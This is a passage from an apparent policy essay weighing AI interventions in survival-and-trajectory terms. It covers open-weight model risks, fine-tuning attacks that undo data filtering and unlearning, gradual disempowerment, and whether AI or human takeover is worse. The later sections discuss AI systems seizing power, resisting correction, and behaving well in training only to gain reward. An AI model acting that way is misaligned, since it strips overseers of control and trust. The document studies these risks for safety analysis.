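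Releasing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall private copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that developers also can't ensure that every copy receives safety updates. A company that keeps its weights closed can still publish them later, which is a reason to wait when the danger is uncertain, unless the leading companies would use the delay to entrench themselves. Irreversibility also protects users, since a government can't later take a released model away from its critics.

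### Four policies

Governments and developers have four main options:

- **Encourage release.** In July 2026 Microsoft organised an open letter that urged the United States not to restrict open weights prematurely. The signatories included Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August, as EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports.
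- **Delay release.** Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software flaws (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the decision). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments.
- **Set capability limits.** The mandatory testing that Amodei proposes would cover open models as well as closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would match the scrutiny to how a model compares with the best closed ones, with the strictest checks for any open model that surpasses them.
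- **Restrict release or use.** Some American officials reportedly considered banning US companies from using Chinese open models, according to PPC Land.

These policies restrict different groups. A ban on use by American companies would not stop hackers abroad from downloading the same models. Amodei opposes such a ban and says it would not address his most serious security concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A rule for American developers would likewise not stop Chinese companies from publishing model weights.

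Z.ai announced its delay in August, and by late September Anthropic was warning that anybody could download GLM-5.3 and use it for cyberattacks, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). A few weeks is long enough to fix some of the flaws a model finds, but far too short to put most other defences in place.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find in a library, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the instructions are alarming.

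Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a framework for estimating it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps:

1. Specify the threat, such as a terrorist who wants to start a pandemic.
2. Estimate the risk without open models.
3. Examine the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence of how much the release would add.
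5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people would try to start a pandemic, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in a given year with existing tools. The total risk is then 0.2% a year. Closed models raise it to 0.3%, because a few people get past the safeguards, and an open model of the same ability raises it to 1%. The marginal risk of releasing the open model is therefore 0.7 percentage points a year. If one in 50 successful attacks led to an existential catastrophe, the release would reduce S by 0.014 percentage points a year. Expected deaths could still be enormous, since a pandemic can kill millions of people without threatening humanity's survival.

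Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research on misuse and found it insufficient to estimate the marginal risk of open models. Two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

Closed models leave records, which is one reason to expect a real difference. joshuasaxe181906 argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that hackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets, which seems to have discouraged many of them. GLM-5.2 removed that risk. An open model can therefore be more useful to a criminal than a somewhat more capable closed model.

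Comparing each new model only with recent ones can also hide a growing danger. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, compared them with three Chinese open models and a version of its own o3 that didn't refuse requests. This is a sensible way to judge a single release. But if ten successive releases from different developers each add 0.1 percentage points to annual risk, the total rises by one point, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024.

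### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a public closed model first reached the open model's score on an index of many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

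Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its own index since January 2026. For hacking ability, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more trustworthy, because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. All these figures leave out closed models that companies use internally but haven't released.

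The same caution applies to developers' own tests. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But on Barry's broader measure, GLM-5.3 was half a year behind.

The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model becomes able to find a new kind of software flaw in January, security teams with access to it have until roughly the summer to fix the worst flaws before criminals can use an open model to find them without being monitored.

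### Misuse, halts and defence

The clearest evidence of misuse potential comes from hacking. AISI tested the open model GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model less than seven months older. A long attempt cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. CAISI, the US government's testing body, similarly found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6 but clearly worse than the strongest closed American models.

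Real attackers have begun to use similar tools. Axios reports that researchers found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Such agents can also run on closed models, so the attack may not have required public weights.

Open weights may threaten survival more by making a halt to AI development less effective than by enabling cyberattacks, which alone are unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. A treaty could stop new training runs, but it couldn't withdraw the models people already have, which they could keep improving. Z.ai, for example, made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. Anyone with the older model's weights, enough chips and good training data could attempt something similar during a halt. And if a published model had a dangerous hidden aim, every copy would have it.

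But open models help safety research. AISI says some of its work requires access to weights, and the recent studies of individual neurons all used open models. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Open models also help defenders who can't send confidential data to another company, or whose legitimate security tests a closed model refuses to run.

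A rough calculation shows that a small change in the rate of safety progress could determine whether open weights raise or lower S. At Bostrom's assumed rates, a two-year halt would cut a 20% risk by 3.8 percentage points. If such a halt has a one in ten chance of happening and public weights would halve its benefit, they lower S by 0.19 points. Five years of the invented pandemic risk brings the total loss to 0.26 points. But if open models raised the annual rate of safety progress from 10% to 10.5%, the risk after five years would be 0.3 points lower, slightly more than offsetting that loss.

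That gain is probably overstated for the newest models. Researchers can do a lot with open models that are a year old, and closed developers can let selected researchers study their weights. Most of the danger comes from the newest and most capable releases. On survival alone, the case for publishing a frontier model immediately is therefore weaker than the case for publishing it a year later.

### Can developers make an open model safe?

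The trade-off would be much easier if dangerous abilities could be permanently left out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Deep Ignorance* by removing dangerous knowledge from the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They used fairly harmless biology related to weapons as a stand-in for the real danger.

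The filter searched each document for suspicious terms and passed any document with at least two of them to a small AI classifier, which decided whether to remove it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and performed about as well on everything else.

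O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the filtered-out material. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text also did not restore the filtered-out knowledge, but it quickly broke the leading alternative safeguard.

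This protection is less impressive when measured in money. The attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 per chip-hour. An attacker who can afford 10,000 steps can probably afford 50,000. Good data may be the bigger obstacle, since experts spent more than $200,000 creating the texts and questions the researchers used. Real weapons data should be harder to assemble, though a state or a well-funded group might manage it.

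Filtering has two other weaknesses. First, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models did well. Adding another safeguard fixed this, but no combination they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents at once. Second, filtering seems to work for specific facts but not for general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking is probably also a difficult case, because it draws on the programming skills that developers most want their models to have.

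Later experiments support this finding. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a way to confine unwanted knowledge to certain parts of a model so that it could be deleted. Restoring the knowledge took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as after strict filtering, but only 50 steps in a model that had "unlearned" it after training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual words from the training data instead of whole documents. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, undoing this took 13 times as much data as undoing unlearning.

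The most promising new method makes a model worse at a subject during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medicine as the unwanted subject. It filtered out medical documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that trained the model to predict medical text badly. The table gives the number of medical tokens an attacker then needed to make the model predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

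| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

Document filtering alone became slightly easier to undo as the models grew, while suppression became more than five times harder to undo. If this trend continues, suppression could be very useful for frontier models. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about 1,500 times as large as the biggest model in the experiment, and 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as 16 long books. (The much larger figure in *Deep Ignorance* comes from a different test and isn't comparable.) These methods could stop a careless amateur and delay a competent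 group, but they can't yet justify publishing a model that would be catastrophic without them.

### Spreading power

Open weights limit how much any one company can control. If a closed developer raises its prices, cuts off its critics or secretly changes a model's values, customers can switch to an open model and keep it. According to *Media Monitor*, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* makes a similar case for activists under authoritarian governments, who have little reason to trust a service that records their questions.

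The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) warns that limiting access to open model weights may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated actors from getting advanced capabilities. AI companies and their suppliers also have commercial interests in this policy, but those interests aren't evidence for or against it. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit from strict rules on open ones. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it would benefit from policies that encourage open models.

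Open weights prevent a monopoly on knowledge of how to build a model, but they do much less to prevent a monopoly on the chips needed to run it. An organisation with 20 H100s can run one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while a company with a million can run 50,000. If AI workers become as important to the economy as human workers are now, the company would have a huge workforce and the organisation would have a very small one, even though both use the same model.

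Open weights are most useful against a group whose model is only slightly ahead of the public one. A three-month lead gives a modest advantage today. During an intelligence explosion, three months might bring several years' worth of progress, and the public model might be no help against a coup.

### What Chinese models carry with them

The best open models are now Chinese, so encouraging people to use open weights means encouraging many of them to use Chinese models. Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of leading through frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper alternatives. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's closed models profitable.

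Chinese law requires public AI services to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbids content that encourages splitting the country. Researchers have tested the effects mostly with questions about Taiwan. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 passed all ten benchmark questions about the island's sovereignty in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, but only one in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

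Censorship can be in a model's weights as well as on its website. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which DeepSeek's R1 avoided politically sensitive questions in several languages, and models trained on its answers learned to do the same. Users can remove a model's refusals, but *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* found that the bias about Taiwan remained. Users may then wrongly assume that an "uncensored" model's answers are neutral.

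The bias can also reach American models. According to its documentation, Nvidia trained one of its models partly on data generated with Chinese models, and tested for unwanted bias only in English. A user in Taipei could therefore choose an American model and still get some of the same slant.

But deliberate censorship isn't the whole explanation. In one study, 15 of 17 chat models answered questions about Taiwan's sovereignty differently in Chinese and English. Much of the text in simplified characters comes from mainland China, so a model could learn the Chinese government's position simply from training on it. Taiwan is also an unusually sensitive subject for the government, so a strong bias there is little evidence of how a model treats honesty, cruelty or the welfare of digital minds.

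A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up much of its control over the model. The Chinese government can't switch off a copy of Kimi K3 running in Brazil, read its users' questions or force an update on them. An American company can do all of this with a closed model, and a government might be able to force it to. A country worried about foreign control might reasonably prefer an open Chinese model to a closed American one, even if it dislikes the Chinese model's values. The best option for such a country would be a competitive open model whose developer also publishes the training data, so that outsiders can look for the source of a bias.

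Chinese developers may not keep releasing open-weight models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, but also for security and "controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two. If the government stopped new releases, users would keep their existing copies but gradually fall behind.

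### Gradual disempowerment

Spreading power among many companies and countries prevents a monopoly, but competition among them might still cause people to lose control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose their influence over society step by step, even if no AI system seizes power or suddenly becomes much more capable.

A bank could replace its loan officers with AI because AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. Its rivals would then have to do the same or lose their customers. Soon the managers who supervise the AI would be the slowest part of the business, so the banks would replace them too. If this happened across the economy, people would lose their wages and governments would come to depend on taxes from AI companies, so politicians would have less reason to care what ordinary people want. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling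 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an extreme version in which people without jobs can no longer afford basic necessities.

This outcome could happen without anyone wanting it, and each decision leading to it may be reasonable on its own. Open models could speed this up, since every bank in the world could cheaply adopt the same AI and no developer could slow them down. Whether this would reduce S or F depends on how much value the future would still have.

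*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for combining human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. AI needs power stations, chip factories and investors, and companies need customers with money to spend. If most people lost their incomes, the resulting crisis might stop AI progress well before humans lost control. Voters would also see unemployment rising for years while they could still elect governments to tax AI companies and share the proceeds.

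This reply works well against the version in which people can't afford food, but less well if governments pay everyone a generous income. The economy could then keep running smoothly, AI could keep improving, and people would have little reason to protest as they lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take international coordination and extensive regulation, and both are harder when power is widely spread. Open models could still help if people used them to understand politics and bargain collectively, but wide access to AI doesn't replace institutions that continue to answer to people who have no economic power.

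### The capability level that would tip the balance

Releasing model weights openly makes misuse easier and AI development harder to halt, but it limits monopoly. Restricting them has roughly the opposite effects. Unlike a restriction, a release can't be reversed later. A restriction in one country provides only part of the safety benefit, because foreign models remain available.

A model's hacking ability alone probably doesn't justify permanently restricting its weights. Defenders can repair software within weeks or months, which is often less time than open models take to match closed ones, and most damage from cyberattacks is recoverable. Delaying release by several months and giving defenders early access deals with much of the problem.

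In biology, however, a gap of three to ten months could be far too short. Writing for Anthropic, Amodei worries that a capable model might let people quickly turn widely available materials into pandemic viruses, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Restriction would become the better policy once an open model could enable someone with basic scientific training to cause a pandemic, after attackers had removed its safeguards, fine-tuned it and given it access to scientific papers. Restriction might also be better for a model that could carry out frontier AI research by itself, because publishing it would make a halt much harder to enforce, though users would still need a lot of chips.

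Open models may already be close to the biological threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored higher than Claude Opus 4 on Epoch AI's general index. This doesn't show that Kimi K2.6 is dangerous, because Anthropic was being cautious and a general score doesn't measure knowledge of viruses. Testers should therefore measure the biological abilities of each leading open model directly.

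Once a model that crosses the threshold is public, restricting others of the same ability achieves little, so a limit would have to cover Chinese and American developers alike. Both governments have an interest in preventing pandemics, and Z.ai's delay suggests that at least one Chinese company will accept some limits. An agreement that covered only pandemic risk would also leave most open models available, preserving most of their value as a check on monopoly.

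| Policy | Survival effect | Trajectory effect |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage immediate release of frontier weights | Probably slightly negative now; possibly a loss of several points once models can help non-experts cause a pandemic. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Probably positive but modest, because it limits monopoly; weaker if a few companies own most chips or one country's values dominate. Low confidence. |
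| Delay release while defenders prepare | Slightly positive compared with immediate release, mainly for cyberattacks. Moderate confidence. | Close to neutral if the delay lasts months; negative if AI advances so fast that months decide who leads. Moderate confidence. |
| Limit release only above a dangerous capability level | Positive, and potentially large if all leading developers comply. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Slightly negative, because the most capable models stay with a few developers. Low confidence. |
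| Restrict all frontier weights | Probably positive if the restriction is international, and near zero if one country acts alone. Low confidence. | Probably negative and possibly large, because it strengthens closed developers and the governments that control them. Moderate confidence in the direction. |

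## How a mixed profile becomes good or bad on balance

Restricting the weights of every frontier model would probably make survival more likely, but it would also give a few developers more power. Several other interventions also have mixed effects. The table compares the main designs of all six interventions. The entries are judgements about the evidence on each design, not measurements. A plus means the effect is probably good, a minus means it is probably bad, and ± means it could go either way. The word in brackets gives the confidence in that direction. Confidence in the size of the effects is low throughout.

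| Intervention | Design | Survival effect | Trajectory effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Unilateral delay or short waiting period | + under 1 point (low) | ± small (low) |
| | Conditional pause | + perhaps several points (moderate) | ± small to moderate (low) |
| | Verified international halt | + potentially the largest gain (moderate, if verification works) | ± possibly large (low) |
| | Permanent ban | + but fading as dangerous AI gets cheaper (low) | − possibly large, if the ban lasts (moderate) |
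| Compute governance | Verification of a joint slowdown | + potentially several points (moderate) | + small while countries share control (low) |
| | Export controls | ± within about 1 point (low) | ± potentially large (low) |
| | Multilateral project | + if it replaces a race (low) | + compared with a one-country project (moderate) |
| Interpretability | Only the developer has the tools | + 1 or 2 points if tools improve (moderate) | ± small to moderate (low) |
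| | Independent auditors have them too | + somewhat more (moderate) | + small (low) |
| Evaluations | Embedded assessors publish findings | + up to 1 point (moderate) | + small (low) |
| | Governments test and can block models | + 1 or 2 points (moderate) | ± small to moderate (low) |
| Safety culture | One company is much more careful | ± within about 1 point (low) | ± potentially large (low) |
| | All leading companies, with binding limits on executives | + about 1 point (moderate) | + possibly large (moderate) |
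| Open weights | Immediate release of frontier models | − small now, perhaps several points later (moderate) | + modest (low) |
| | Limits only above a dangerous capability level | + potentially large (moderate) | − small (low) |
| | Restriction of all frontier weights | + if international (low) | − possibly large (moderate) |

Binding limits on executives are the only design with positive effects on both S and F and moderate confidence in each. Whether most of the others are good or bad on balance depends on how much F a gain in S is worth.

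### The break-even rule

The value of the future is roughly V = S × F. If an intervention changes S₀ to S₁ and F₀ to F₁, it does harm when S₁ × F₁ is less than S₀ × F₀, which is the same as

F₁ / F₀ < S₀ / S₁.

An intervention is harmful when the proportional loss in F outweighs the proportional gain in S. Suppose that S is 80%, F is 10%, and an intervention raises S by one point. A fall in F of about 0.12 points, to 9.88% (10% × 80/81), cancels the gain. If S is 65% and F is 50%, cancelling the same one-point rise in S takes a fall in F of about 0.76 points, to 49.24% (50% × 65/66).

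It is easier to estimate how likely a policy is to cause a specific disaster, such as a lasting dictatorship that halves the value of the future, than to judge whether it would lower F by 0.12 points. The table shows how likely the policy would have to be to cause such a disaster to cancel a one-point gain in S. The first four rows use values that Forethought considers reasonable, and the last is for someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely.

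| S | F | Fall in F that cancels one point of S | The same fall as a share of F | Added chance of halving F that cancels one point of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.12 points | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 65% | 50% | 0.76 points | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.05 points | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 50% | 4.5 points | 9.1% | 18% |

In the first four rows, the fall in points varies widely, but the probability in the last column stays between 2% and 3%. This is because the harm is a share of F, so F cancels out. People who disagree about how good the future will be can therefore agree about a policy if they agree about S and about how likely the policy is to halve F. Disagreement about S matters more, since someone who thinks humanity has only a 10% chance of survival should accept an 18% risk of halving F to gain one point of survival.

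If S is 80%, the rule implies that a two-year halt that raised S by 3.8 points would be good on balance as long as its chance of halving F was below 9%. The limit is 1.7% for a 126-day delay that raised S by 0.7 points, and 0.8% for export controls that raised S by a third of a point. Export controls might plausibly raise or lower the risk of a lasting dictatorship by more than 0.8%, so their trajectory effect probably decides whether they are good or bad.

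### Rescues in badly run worlds

The calculation so far treats a future as equally good whether or not humanity needed rescuing to reach it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement that introduced the SF model, gives a reason to expect a future that depended on a rescue to be worse than average. If an intervention prevented a catastrophe, the world must have been close to one, and a world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways too.

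In Forethought's example, the world is equally likely to be in one of two states. In the well-run state, F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run state, F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Averaged over both, F is 10% and the risk is 20%. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened without our intervention. By Bayes' rule, the chance that we live in the badly run state is

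0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%.

Expected F then falls from 10% to 1.9% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%), so raising S by one point is worth only about a fifth as much as it seemed.

The discount is slightly larger if we apply the definition of F strictly. Well-run worlds survive more often, so F given survival is about 12% in this example. A safety measure that removes a twentieth of the risk in both states raises S by one point overall, but a loss of 0.2% of F's value cancels the gain, compared with 1.2% before.

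The size of the discount depends on the intervention. Mandatory testing does little good if the government ignores the results, so it mostly prevents catastrophes in worlds with a competent government. In the extreme case, a measure removes the whole 2% risk in the well-governed world and does nothing in the badly governed one. Such a measure also raises S by one point, but the futures it saves have an F of 19%, ten times the 1.9% in Forethought's calculation. The argument is therefore strongest against emergency measures that would work even in a badly governed world.

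Forethought acknowledges an argument in the other direction. Nobody knows how much capability an ideal algorithm could get out of each computing operation. If it is a lot, AI will become dangerous more quickly, which makes takeover more likely, but each operation could also produce more value in a good future. Preventing a takeover would then be evidence that the future has more potential than we thought. Forethought finds this argument weaker because it is unclear how strong either connection is, but accepts that this is debatable.

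A bigger reason for caution is that the two states in the example differ by a factor of 19 in both risk and F. Suppose instead the well-run state has an F of 12% and a risk of 15%, and the badly run state has an F of 8% and a risk of 25%. Learning that we prevented a catastrophe then lowers expected F only from 10% to 9.5%. Forethought's argument seems right about the direction of the effect, but the fivefold discount comes from the numbers chosen.

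### How moral views change the verdict

People who agree about all these probabilities can still disagree about an intervention for moral reasons. One example is a verified two-year halt, which would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 16.2% at Bostrom's assumed rate of safety progress.

On a total view, the value of the future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, including that of people who don't exist yet. The halt raises S from 80% to 83.8%, which makes the expected future 4.75% more valuable before counting any trajectory effect. The deaths during the two years matter, but they are very few compared with the number of people who might live later.

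A view concerned only with people now alive gives a different answer. On the simplest assumptions in Bostrom's model, an immediate launch gives them an expected 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 more years of life. With the halt, about 95.1% of them live to see the launch, which then succeeds with a probability of 83.8%. Including the time they live while they wait, they can expect

0.951 × 0.838 × 1,400 + 2 ≈ 1,118 years.

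The halt is therefore very slightly bad for them. If the risk started at 50%, the same halt would raise their expected years from 700 to 794. Trajectory effects matter on this view too, because people who live for centuries may spend that time under whatever government results from the halt.

Another view with a similar motivation puts much more weight on trajectory. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, a written discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), the researcher Michael St Jules defended the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". He sees no benefit in bringing future people into existence for their own sake, but if they are going to exist, he wants their lives to go well. On this view, preventing extinction helps the billions of people alive now, while improving the future could help vastly more people. Someone who holds this view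 should judge the halt mainly by whether it leads to better institutions or to permanent surveillance.

MacAskill objected that nearly anything we do now changes which people are born later, so we can't make particular future people better off. St Jules replied that it can still be better for a happier person to exist instead of a less happy one, even if it is no better for either of them to exist than for neither to exist.

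The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a harder problem. In this version of his example, each number measures how well a person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C seem equally good, because they contain the same number of people at the same levels of wellbeing. C and D contain the same three people and the same total of 9, so a utilitarian should also rank them equally. (Mogensen wrote that D has the higher total, but the argument works either way.) D differs from A only by adding a happy person. If adding happy people is neutral, D is no better than A, so B is no better than A either. But B replaces a miserable life with two good ones, so it should be better than A.

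St Jules found the example fairly compelling as an argument against a single ranking of all outcomes, but he kept his view. The example makes it harder to defend treating the creation of happy people as exactly neutral, but it doesn't show that creating them matters as much as helping people who will exist anyway.

On suffering-focused views, making survival more likely can be bad. In the *Discussion Thread* of the 2025 debate, one participant wrote that only reducing suffering matters, so extinction isn't bad in itself. Another thought that on our current trajectory the far future would on average be worse than nothing, so making it more likely does harm. If F is −10% in the SF model, for example, the halt lowers the expected value from −8% (0.8 × −10%) to about −8.4% (0.838 × −10%).

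The survival term has changed sign, but the trajectory term hasn't, because a higher F is still better. The halt would be good on this view if it raised F by at least 0.45 points, for instance by giving people time to agree on protections for digital minds. Somebody in the thread asked why people with this view don't try to make extinction more likely, and one person replied that doing so would break good rules against lying and killing.

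AI takeover complicates the suffering-focused view because takeover and extinction can have very different effects on suffering. An AI with no interest in consciousness might fill space with worthless structures that can't suffer. An AI that has learned partly human values may create many more minds and may treat them badly. MichaelStJules (2021), in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks*, worried that safety work could make the first outcome less likely and vast suffering more likely.

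The commenter steve2152 replied by comparing alignment to darts. The bullseye is the peaceful, prosperous future that almost everyone wants. Some other parts of the board have very negative scores, because an AI that nearly shares human values could cause enormous suffering. A dart that misses the board and hits the wall scores zero. Suppose the bullseye scores 10 and the bad parts score −20. Better aim lowers the total by 200 if it moves ten darts from the wall to the bad parts, but raises it by 300 if it moves ten from the bad parts to the bullseye.

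steve2152 thinks developers will easily hit the board without help, because everyone wants AI that does roughly what they ask. Better aim should then reduce suffering. The commercial success of AI models that follow instructions supports this, though much more capable models might generalise differently. St Jules wasn't convinced that moving towards the bullseye would always help, because an AI closer to human values might also create more minds that could suffer in a conflict. On a suffering-focused view, then, it matters which safety work people do. Guarding against an error that reverses an AI's goals looks much safer than trying to give it the full range of human values.

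On a total view, how much trajectory matters also depends on another moral question, whether value grows in proportion to resources. In the discussion hosted by Tremlett, MacAskill described a happy civilisation that ends war, restores nature and flourishes for five billion years, but never leaves the solar system. Humanity could reach about 10²² stars, so if value grows in proportion to resources, this civilisation achieves less than one part in 10²² of what is possible. MacAskill finds that hard to believe. If value instead has a fairly low ceiling, the civilisation might already achieve more than half of the value possible. Losing distant galaxies would then be a small harm, and many trajectory effects would matter less.

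### Who takes control if AI doesn't

Preventing AI takeover is usually the largest survival benefit of a safety measure, but the value of preventing it depends partly on who ends up in control instead. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a person or small group using AI.

Davidson starts from the claim that AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human does. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life sometimes still does, whereas AI developers try to reward honesty and kindness. Developers can also watch a model much more closely than a society can watch its members.

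But the comparison has to be between an AI that would seize power and a human who would. An AI takeover is evidence that alignment failed. Davidson thinks it is stronger evidence that developers failed to make the AI accept correction than that they failed to give it good values. A human who seizes power is likely to be unusually narcissistic and ruthless, and may also enjoy cruelty or want revenge. Davidson also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler would, although the human could avoid many of them by following AI advice.

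Davidson acknowledges that future training could weaken this argument. Developers increasingly train models by rewarding success on automated tasks, such as writing working software. This might give models drives to finish tasks and use resources efficiently, which would be poor guides to running the universe. A dictator might also behave better once nobody could threaten them.

Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* raised many objections. One thought the argument was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because hard alignment makes AI takeover more likely and makes the values of the AI that takes over worse. Another pointed out that a smart AI would behave well during training to get its reward, whatever its goals. If so, the kindness of current models is weak evidence of how kind a model that could take over would be.

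Critics also argued that AI is much more likely than humans to cause human extinction, because almost no human wants that. The reply was that a dictator who no longer needed other people might replace nearly all of them with more agreeable AI companions. This is possible, but the critics can reasonably answer that if some people survive, humanity has at least a chance of recovery.

The commenters also disagreed about what a dictator would do with distant galaxies. One thought that even a cruel dictator would have few strong preferences about places they would never see, so most of the universe might turn out fine. Another expected a dictator to send machines everywhere to store energy and extend their own life. Which of them is right matters a lot on a total view, where nearly all the value is far away, but very little to people who care only about those alive today.

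Even if Davidson is right, preventing AI takeover can still be good, because the alternative needn't be a dictatorship. Suppose that a future with widely shared power is worth 12% of the best feasible one, a future after AI takeover 2%, and a future under a human dictator only 1%. If a fraction h of the AI takeovers we prevent lead to a human takeover instead, each one we prevent improves the future on average by

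12 × (1 − h) + 1 × h − 2 = 10 − 11h points.

This is positive unless h is above 91%. If the dictator is sadistic and the future under them is worth −20%, the limit falls to 31%. So whether a safety measure is good on balance depends on how often it replaces an AI takeover with a human one, and how bad that human would be.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that some leading alignment techniques probably make human misuse more likely. Nobody can use an AI to carry out a long plan for seizing power unless the AI reliably does what they want. Training on human feedback makes models more useful to everyone, including people with bad aims. Tools for editing a model's aims, and training that makes it accept correction, carry the same danger.

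An AI with static alignment has goals that match its operators' current goals, while an AI with dynamic alignment keeps following its operators even when they change their minds. Dynamic alignment makes a later takeover by the AI less likely but is more useful to someone who gradually becomes a tyrant. Developers could in principle align an AI with the interests of every being that matters morally, leaving no one outside that group for it to harm, but people with access to the model could retrain it.

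Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about governance. They think that easing the race to build AI and requiring outside experts to assess models would often reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse. This seems right for easing the race, but it is less certain for mandatory assessment if the government can also block models, since it could abuse that power.

AI could come to make most decisions without a takeover. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. But a mistake in choosing the AI's values would be much harder to correct if the handover were irreversible.

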